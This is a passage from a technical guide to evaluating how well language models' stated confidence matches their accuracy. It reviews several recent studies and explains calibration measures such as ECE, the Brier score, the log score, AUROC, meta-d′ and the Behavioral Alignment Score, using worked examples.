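Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, given their sex and the age they have already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess falls within the margin. It is low for a man who has reached 80 when the margin is 20 years, and high for a newborn when the margin is one year.

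At the one-year margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. At the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the chance of being right was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A model that guessed as well as possible but always stated the same confidence would have a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The average slope was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. All the models guessed about equally well. Their average chances of success were between 48% and 55%, and the best possible was 56.8%, so the differences in slope came mostly from the stated confidence.

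Some models may have memorised the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only replies with no evidence of table use, but this left 45 questions or fewer for each of those three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence that reasoning models have an advantage. Almost none of their replies showed clear use of the tables, yet their slopes were 0.18 and 0.33, lower than those of every chat model except Gemini 2.5 Flash.

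### What noise alone can produce

A perfectly calibrated model can show a hard-easy effect. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 50% right. The model can't tell for certain which kind it has been given, but it has a clue that is correct three times in four. When the clue suggests an easy question, the model's accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, so it states 80%. When the clue suggests a hard question, its accuracy is 60%, so it states 60%. Both figures are exactly right, but grouping the questions by true difficulty gives a different impression:

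| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Hard | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

The two errors cancel out only because the test contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions. If 80% were hard, the same model would state 67% on average and get 58% right, an overconfidence of nine points. That matches the overall gap Michael and colleagues found, and they accept that hard questions account for part of it. They explain the hard-easy effect similarly, saying that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. LifeEval is stronger evidence of a real failing, because the prompt states the margin, so the model doesn't have to guess whether a one-year margin is harder than a twenty-year one.

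Luck can produce a similar pattern when researchers sort models or people by their scores. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and always state 70% confidence, the lowest-scoring quarter on a 20-question test will get about 57% right and the highest-scoring quarter about 83%. The first group will look overconfident by about 13 points and the second underconfident by about 13, although all the models are the same.

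The ends of the scale can add to the effect. A model that should state 100% can only err downwards, and someone guessing on the 50% to 100% scale that Cash and colleagues used for some tasks can only err upwards.

A tester can check for these effects by sorting the models by their scores on half of the questions and measuring overconfidence on the other half. In the example with 100 models, the pattern would then disappear. The tester can also set difficulty without using the model's own answers, as LifeEval does.

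The tester can also simulate a calibrated model. A program marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, then repeats the original analysis on the simulated results. If the simulated pattern is as strong as the real one, chance alone could explain the real pattern.

It helps to group the answers by stated confidence as well as by difficulty. The model with the unreliable clue would show no error when its answers are grouped by confidence. But this grouping can mislead too, because random errors in stated confidence make the highest confidence levels look too high and the lowest look too low.

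### Claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who perform badly at a task tend to overestimate themselves the most. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, claim to have found a similar pattern in four models, each of which answered 6,000 questions. The claim depends mostly on Kimi K2, which had 23.3% accuracy and 95.7% mean confidence. The other three don't follow the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 80.9%, but was overconfident by 18.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 75.4% accurate and overconfident by 10.6 points.

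Kimi K2's results probably contain a marking fault. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses between four endings to a passage and random guesses would score about 25%. The paper also reports standard deviations that are too large for a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence is 99.5, which limits the standard deviation to about 7, but the paper reports 16.1. Claude Haiku 4.5's mean limits it to about 35, but the paper reports 41.0 and treats this wide spread as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence well. Either some of the recorded confidences were outside the scale or the standard deviations are wrong.

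Even with sound data, a difference in overconfidence between models may have a simpler explanation, which is that they all state similarly high confidence but differ in accuracy. If every model states about 95%, the least accurate one will be the most overconfident. Sun and colleagues found almost this pattern. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 had mean confidence of 94% or 95%, but their accuracy was 35%, 63% and 73%.

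Sun and colleagues base their own Dunning-Kruger claim on a different result. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by more than 25 points for each ten-point fall in stated confidence, so the models were more overconfident when they were less sure. Noise in stated confidence can't explain this, because it would make accuracy fall less steeply. But the models may still recognise which questions are harder and express that difference within a narrow range of high figures, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they are unaware of their limits. Correcting the figures afterwards could remove much of this distortion.

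### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and unknowable facts. Each model answered every question three times. The main measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. The table shows the four best results and the five worst.

| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its own accuracy |
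|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

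The last five models scored worse than the paper's baseline of 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This doesn't prove that they are poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than the baseline. The last column shows the score each model would get by always stating its own accuracy, calculated as accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than that. The other four were still poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.124 and 0.198.

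The paper's main conclusion is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores don't show this clearly, because Claude Opus 4.6's lead disappears when they are rounded. A smoothed version of ECE supports the conclusion better, with scores of 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Overconfidence was also far from universal. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall. Flash-Lite was also one of the newest models in the study, so a recent release did not guarantee good calibration. These results describe models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

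The better models usually stated 25% confidence but guessed correctly much more often, so some of the questions meant to be unknowable probably had an answer that was easy to guess. For example, a common colour for kiosks is a better guess than an unusual one. Testers can check for this problem by seeing whether people with no access to the facts score above chance.

### Comparisons with people

Comparing models with people can show whether overconfidence comes from the questions or from the model. If people and models are equally accurate on the same questions but the models are more confident, the questions alone can't explain the difference. People and models both usually overestimate themselves to some degree, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*.

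Sun and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o were about equally accurate on the checked questions (66% and 68%), but people stated 70% confidence on average, while GPT-4o stated 94%. Across the full 10,000 questions, the five models overestimated their accuracy by 22 to 59 points. GPT-3.5 had the highest figure, but its 35% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. It may have strongly favoured one answer, or the marking may have been faulty, so its figure is a poor measure of overconfidence.

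The people, unlike the models, received a bonus under a rule that rewarded honest confidence. For one question, a computer drew a random percentage. If it was below the person's stated confidence, they won a prize if their answer was right. Otherwise, they won the prize with a probability equal to the random percentage. Their best strategy was to state their true confidence, because any other figure could leave them with the worse of the two chances. The researchers also excluded people who had stated less than 50% on about half of the questions or more, though this raised average human confidence by less than two points.

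Confidence Bench's human score comes from only one tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is too little evidence to show how models compare with people in general.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models how sure they were of the facts they had used and of their reasoning. A test like this could help locate the source of overconfidence, as long as someone marks the facts and the reasoning separately from the answer. However, confidence in the parts correlated with confidence in the answer at up to 0.92, so for some models the extra questions may have added little information.

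In a second experiment, people answered questions alone and could then revise their answers. Seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence raised their accuracy by about 7 points and their overconfidence by 7.6 points. Seeing only the answer raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points.

### Estimates before and after a task

Cash and colleagues tested whether people and models adjust their confidence after doing a task. In three of their five studies, participants predicted how many questions they would get right, answered them without being told the results, and then estimated how many they had got right. The tasks were to identify 20 sketches, answer 22 trivia questions and answer 30 questions about unpublished university facts. The table shows the average error, in number of questions, of the estimates made before and after each task.

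| Participant | Sketches | Trivia | University facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

The results are more mixed than Bittel reported in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a news article from Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked. Bittel wrote that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations, but Claude Haiku's estimates improved on both tasks it was given, and Claude Sonnet's improved on one. People's estimates clearly improved on the sketches but not on the trivia, and their improvement on the university facts could have been chance. ChatGPT's estimates never improved, and Gemini's got worse every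 time. The most extreme case was Gemini on the sketches. It predicted that it would identify 10 out of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right.

This design can show whether a model uses its experience of a task, which a single confidence figure can't. But a model can predict its total score accurately without knowing which answers are wrong. On the university facts, Claude Sonnet predicted 18.9 correct answers and got 19.3, yet the AUROC of its confidence in individual answers was 0.52, hardly better than chance. The researchers also ran each model 30 or 100 times on the same questions, which shows how much its replies vary but not whether the result would hold for other questions.

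### A checklist for judging someone else's test

- Look for accuracy and mean confidence on each question set. An overall difference can hide overconfidence on one set and underconfidence on another.
- Compare accuracy with random guessing. A score far below chance often means that the marking is faulty or that the model favours one answer.
- Check that the confidence figures are possible on the scale used, and find out how the researchers dealt with replies in the wrong format.
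- Count the excluded questions and replies. Be cautious if the researchers left out refusals or expressions of doubt.
- Ask who checked the answer key, and whether strong models did better on the checked questions than on the rest.
- Consider whether the model could have seen the questions or the underlying facts in training.
- If some questions are supposed to be unknowable, see whether anyone confirmed that guesses succeed no more often than chance.
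- Count different questions, not repeated runs. A category with 50 questions can detect only large differences.
- For claims about difficulty or skill, find out whether the researchers sorted and measured with the same answers. If so, ask for a split-half check or a simulation.
- Work out what a model would score by always stating its own accuracy, and compare the result with that as well as with random guessing.
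- In comparisons with people, check that both groups had the same questions, confidence scale and access to information, and look at how many people took part.
- Note the exact model versions and dates. A result for one version may not apply to the next.

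## How to score calibration

Once a tester has marked the answers, each one has a stated confidence, c, and an outcome, y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most calibration measures use only these two values. The following invented results for 20 answers show how these measures work.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
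| 70% | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% |

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is the mean difference between confidence and outcome:

overconfidence = mean of (cᵢ − yᵢ) = mean confidence − accuracy

Mean confidence in the example is (10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.76, and accuracy is 0.60, so overconfidence is 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the same quantity the calibration gap.

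The weakness of this measure is that opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for ten answers and gets seven right, then states 60% for ten others and gets eight right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its measured overconfidence is zero, even though each stated confidence is off by 20 points.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by measuring the gap within each group of answers before averaging:

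ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, aₖ is their accuracy, cₖ is their mean confidence and N is the total number of answers. In the example, the three gaps are 0.20, 0.033 and 0.25, so:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.16

Here ECE equals the overconfidence because the model is overconfident in all three groups. For the model whose errors cancel, ECE is 0.20 and overconfidence is zero. ECE is never smaller than the size of the overconfidence, but it has no sign, so a high ECE alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident.

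A reliability diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident by plotting each group's accuracy against its confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. In the example, the groups with stated confidence of 90%, 70% and 50% have accuracies of 70%, 67% and 25%, so all three points lie below the diagonal.

### Bins, ties and sample size

The example needs no bins, because the model uses only three confidence levels. When a model uses many, researchers usually divide the scale into 10 or 15 bins of equal width and treat each bin as a group. Wide bins can hide errors: for the model with cancelling errors, a single bin from 50% to 100% would reduce the ECE from 0.20 to zero.

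Splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows this for a decision model called Laya, whose confidence scores may not be comparable with stated percentages. Laya's average ECE on the same data rose from 0.133 with 5 bins to 0.143 with 10 and 0.156 with 20. The recalibrated scores still did better than the originals under every binning rule, so comparisons within a study can still hold when a change of bins alters the ECE values.

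Round numbers make ECE more sensitive to the choice of bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU was mostly 90, 95 or 100, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. With ten bins, 90% falls exactly on a boundary. The definition in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts it in the bin that runs from just above 80% to 90%, while some programs put it in the same bin as 95%. That definition also has no bin for a confidence of exactly 0%.

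Some researchers replace equal-width bins with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), this change raised the median ECE of stated confidence from 0.075 to 0.156 for Sonnet 5 and from 0.073 to 0.123 for Fable 5.1. Jev, a decision model with almost continuous confidence scores, hardly changed (0.157 to 0.154). The paper describes the order of the models as stable, but Sonnet 5's clear lead over Jev disappears. The paper suggests that round numbers account for part of the advantage of stated confidence under equal-width bins. The higher figures may be partly an artefact, because equal-mass bins have to split answers with the same stated confidence arbitrarily, which can raise ECE but never lower it.

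A third approach, ECESweep, uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it throughout. ECESweep avoids an arbitrary choice of bin count, but if a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it may produce very few bins, which can hide calibration errors. If a model states only a handful of distinct confidence values, giving each value its own bin is simpler.

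Small samples raise ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model stated the same 20 confidence figures as the model in the example, its ECE would average about 0.12, because the share of correct answers in a group of four to ten rarely matches the stated percentage exactly. The example's ECE of 0.16 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. For a calibrated model that uses 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, the average ECE is about 0.08 on 100 answers and 0.02 on 2,000. A tester can estimate this average for any set of stated figures by simulating a calibrated model. Testers should compare ECE only between tests of similar size.

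When a model gives nearly all its answers the same high confidence, ECE mostly reflects accuracy. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.03 on questions where its accuracy is 92% and 0.35 on questions where its accuracy is 60%.

### The Brier score and its three parts

As a formula, the Brier score is:

Brier = mean of (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 70%, a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one adds 0.49. At 50%, either adds 0.25. The total for the 20 answers is 4.84, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.242. Lower scores are better, and a model that always writes 50% scores 0.25.

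If a is overall accuracy, and each group contains answers with the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

- uncertainty = a(1 − a)
- reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

Uncertainty is the score the model would get by always stating its own accuracy. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is the credit for separating answers into groups with different accuracy. In the example:

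0.242 = 0.240 + 0.0328 − 0.0308

The model gives higher confidence to better answers, which improves its score, but its miscalibration worsens the score by slightly more. Replacing its stated confidences of 90%, 70% and 50% with the measured accuracies of 70%, 67% and 25% would remove this penalty and lower the score to 0.209. The improvement would probably be smaller on new answers, because those accuracies come from the same 20 answers used to compute the score.

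This split can show why a signal with low ECE is still not very useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had a ten-bin ECE of 0.033, about the same as a probe of the models' internal states (0.034). But its resolution was 0.032, lower than that of the probe (0.052) or a signal based on behavioural consensus (0.064), so its Brier score was the worst of the three, at 0.171 against 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for consensus. In nine of the ten settings, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50%. It stayed close to the overall accuracy, which kept ECE low but did little to identify the right answers.

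The Brier score can improve without any change in how well a model judges its answers, because the score's uncertainty term depends on accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, and training raises that accuracy from 60% to 90%, its Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Its confidence is still useless for finding errors, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A comparison before and after fine-tuning should therefore report all three parts of the score: reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

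### The log score

The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

log score = mean of −ln(cᵢ) for right answers and −ln(1 − cᵢ) for wrong ones

Log loss has the same form as the loss in pre-training, but applies to whether an answer is right instead of to the next token. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. The example scores 0.713, which is worse than the 0.693 for always writing 50%, although its Brier score was better than the one for always writing 50%.

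The two measures disagree because the log score penalises confident errors more heavily. If the model had written 99% instead of 90% for one of its wrong answers, its Brier score would have risen from 0.242 to 0.251, but its log score from 0.713 to 0.828.

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the log score infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by capping confidence slightly below 100%. A wrong answer at the cap scores 4.6 if the cap is 99% and 9.2 if it is 99.99%. For a model that often writes 100%, the cap can affect the score more than any real difference in calibration, so testers should report the cap they used.

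### Why proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really assigns to being right. It is strictly proper if every other figure does worse. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

If a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p, so the score is strictly proper: stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −p ln(c) − (1 − p)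 ln(1 − c), which is lowest when p/c = (1 − p)/(1 − c), meaning c = p.

The score uses squared differences because absolute differences would reward exaggeration. The mean of |c − y| has expected value p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.6, stating 60% would score 0.48, and stating 100% would get a better (lower) score of 0.40.

ECE isn't a proper scoring rule. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can push it towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy. On a finite test, this can even give a lower ECE than stating the true probabilities. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of ten others. If it states those probabilities, its ECE averages about 0.10. If it states 70% for all 20, its ECE averages about 0.07, because the random errors in the two halves partly cancel. The expected Brier score is lower for the true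 probabilities (0.17) than for the constant 70% (0.21).

A forecaster that learns the results along the way can also lower its ECE by misstating its confidence, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains. Suppose it states 50% confidence in each of ten answers, and seven turn out to be right. It then meets four questions that it knows it will get wrong. Stating 0% for these would be honest, but if it states 50%, seven of the 14 answers given that confidence are right, and ECE falls from 0.14 to zero.

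A small theoretical literature looks for calibration measures that never reward a dishonest confidence figure. A measure that is always zero meets this requirement, as *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) points out, so the measure must also detect miscalibration. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a squared version of binned calibration error meets the honesty requirement if the choice of bins doesn't depend on the outcomes. However, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no measure can fully satisfy all the requirements at once when forecasts come one after another.

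When a model chooses its own answer, a proper scoring rule rewards an accurate probability for that answer, even if the answer is wrong. A model that replied "banana" to every question with 0% confidence could get every question wrong and still have a perfect Brier score of zero. Evaluations therefore need to report accuracy alongside the score, especially if developers use the score as a training target.

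### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, a tester compares every right answer with every wrong one. The example has 12 right and 8 wrong answers, which make 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 47 pairs, and 32 are ties, which count half:

AUROC = (47 + 32 / 2) / 96 = 0.656

A third of the pairs are ties, so the score depends on how ties are counted. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a formula that counts only pairs in which the correct answer has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give 0.49 for the example and zero for a model that always writes 60%. Counting each tie as half gives that model the correct score of 0.5.

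Ties also limit how high AUROC can go. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and states 95% confidence for 90 answers and lower confidence for the other ten. Even if those ten were all wrong, AUROC would be only 0.75, because the remaining ten errors would be tied with the right answers at 95%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidence figures, so it doesn't detect overconfidence. It can also rise when a tester combines easy and hard question sets. A model that states 90% for every easy question and 60% for every hard one will score above 0.5 on the mixture, even though its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set.

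### Why one score is not enough

The table compares the example model with a model that is also 60% accurate but always states 60% confidence, and with a version of the example model whose stated confidences are replaced by the measured accuracies.

| Measure | Example model | Always 60% | Example model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
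| ECE | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.209 |
| Log score | 0.713 | 0.673 | 0.609 |
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.5 | 0.656 |

The constant model is at least slightly better than the example model by every measure except AUROC. But only the example model gives any indication of which answers are wrong, and a simple correction makes it the best of the three. Neither ECE nor AUROC alone shows this, because the corrected model has the same ECE as the constant model and the same AUROC as the original.

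No single score covers accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so a tester needs at least accuracy, overconfidence, a proper score and AUROC.

### Meta-d′: confidence relative to task performance

A model that is better at a task often has a higher AUROC without being any better at judging its own answers. When a task is easy for a model, most of its errors come from borderline cases, which it can recognise because the evidence is weak. Right and wrong answers on a hard task rest on similarly weak evidence, so even a perfect judge would struggle to separate them. Fine-tuning may therefore raise AUROC just by improving the answers, which complicates comparisons before and after training.

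Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory. In a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, each review produces some amount of internal evidence. The theory assumes that the evidence for positive reviews and the evidence for negative ones follow two normal curves with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

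d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer, who used all the available evidence, would have produced the observed confidence ratings for right and wrong answers. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, so the confidence ratings reflect only part of the evidence behind the answers.

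*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model classified 20,000 film reviews as positive or negative, classified 10,000 sentences as spoken or written, and judged whether someone had removed a "the" from each of 10,000 sentences. It gave each answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

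| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| Film reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| Film reviews | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| Spoken or written | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| Spoken or written | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
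| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1. GPT-5's AUROC varied widely between tasks, but its M-ratio did not differ significantly, which suggests that the evidence changed but the model's use of it did not. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on film reviews had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on spoken and written sentences.

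On the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly ranked the models similarly, so the extra calculation for the M-ratio matters most when task performance differs. AUROC more directly measures whether confidence will help to find errors.

The M-ratio also relies on the strong assumption that the two curves are normal and have the same spread, which may not be true. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the ratio isn't fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency to give high ratings. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 10,000 sentences, the interval for Mistral's M-ratio on the missing "the" ran from 0.58 to 0.81. Wrong labels may also be a problem, particularly for the film reviews, where a d′ above 3 implies that only about 5% of answers were wrong.

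In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues built a related measure from the gap between a model's actual d′ and the d′ it would need under ideal self-judgement. It varies less than ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, and they present this as evidence that it separates self-judgement from task ability. Low variation is not enough to show this, because a measure that always gave the same score would not vary at all, yet it would not measure self-judgement.

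The M-ratio suits questions with two possible answers. Some researchers apply it to open questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that this calculates d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, which pushes their ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. He withdrew his own earlier M-ratio results for this reason and now uses an information measure:

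normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and I is the average amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. In the 20-answer example, H is 0.673 and I is 0.064, so knowing the confidence removes about 10% of the uncertainty. But with so few answers, confidences unrelated to correctness would produce an I of about 0.05 by chance. Cacioli estimates this chance value by shuffling the confidences many times, then subtracts it from I.

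His results also show how much any of these measures depends on how answers are marked, although they concern token probabilities rather than stated confidence. His original program failed to recognise 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After he corrected this, Mistral-7B fell from first to third of four models.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

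In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) for users deciding whether to accept an answer or do without it. A user with threshold t accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. Accepting a wrong answer therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%.

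These costs make the threshold the break-even point. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. BAS then averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Users with thresholds above c abstain and earn nothing, so only thresholds from 0 to c count:

- score for a right answer = c
- score for a wrong answer = c + ln(1 − c)

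BAS is the mean of these scores over all answers, and higher is better. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. The 20-answer example has a BAS of 0.190, compared with 0.233 for always stating 60% and 0.266 for the corrected model.

BAS is a proper scoring rule, because the expected score, c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), is highest when the stated confidence c equals the probability p of being right. But it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 95% lowers the expected score by 0.127, while stating 65% lowers it by 0.038. The Brier score penalises these two errors equally. The log score also penalises 95% more than 65% in this case, but it gives a right answer stated at 10% confidence the same penalty as a wrong answer stated at 90%. Under BAS, the right answer scores 0.1 and the wrong one scores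 −1.40.

BAS also handles the "banana" problem. A model that always states 0% confidence scores zero, the same as never answering, and can raise its score only by giving correct answers with confidence above 0%.

Wu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of twelve models. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium model had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and were about equally good at ranking their answers. Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26) because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. This is better evidence that ECE can miss extreme errors than the paper's constructed example of two models with "identical ECE", which averages |c − y| over individual answers and so doesn't measure ECE. By that formula, a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 70% would have an error of 0.42.

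BAS penalises near-certain errors so heavily that a single one can dominate the result, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes in applying BAS to AI agents. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores −8.21, whereas a cap of 99.9% would make it −5.91. They also found that BAS and the log score were highly correlated in practice, because confident errors dominated both. BAS is easier to interpret as the result of a decision, but it may add little to a report that already includes the log score.

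Weighting every threshold equally is also a choice. Wu and colleagues offer a version that weights high thresholds more heavily, for uses where errors are dangerous, and it remains proper. A user who knows the relevant threshold can calculate the score at that threshold alone. At 80%, a user of the example model would accept the ten answers stated at 90%, gain 7 points and lose 12, for a net loss of 5, and would have done better to ignore the model. At 60%, the user would accept 16 answers, gain 11 points and lose 7.5, for a net gain of 3.5.

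### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model too confident on average? | Overconfidence | 0.16 | Opposite errors cancel |
| Does each stated figure match accuracy? | ECE, with a reliability diagram | 0.16 | Depends on bins and sample size; a constant figure can score zero |
| How good are the stated probabilities overall? | Brier score and its three parts | 0.242 | Changes with accuracy |
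| How good are they if near-certain errors count heavily? | Log score | 0.713 | Infinite for a wrong answer at 100% unless capped |
| Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.656 | Ignores the size of the figures; affected by ties and task difficulty |
| How much of the evidence behind the answers does the confidence use? | M-ratio (meta-d′ / d′) | Not applicable without two-option answers | Needs thousands of answers and strong assumptions |
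| Does the confidence help a user decide when to accept an answer? | BAS | 0.190 | Sensitive to the cap and to a few extreme errors |

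## How to tell what post-training did to a model's confidence

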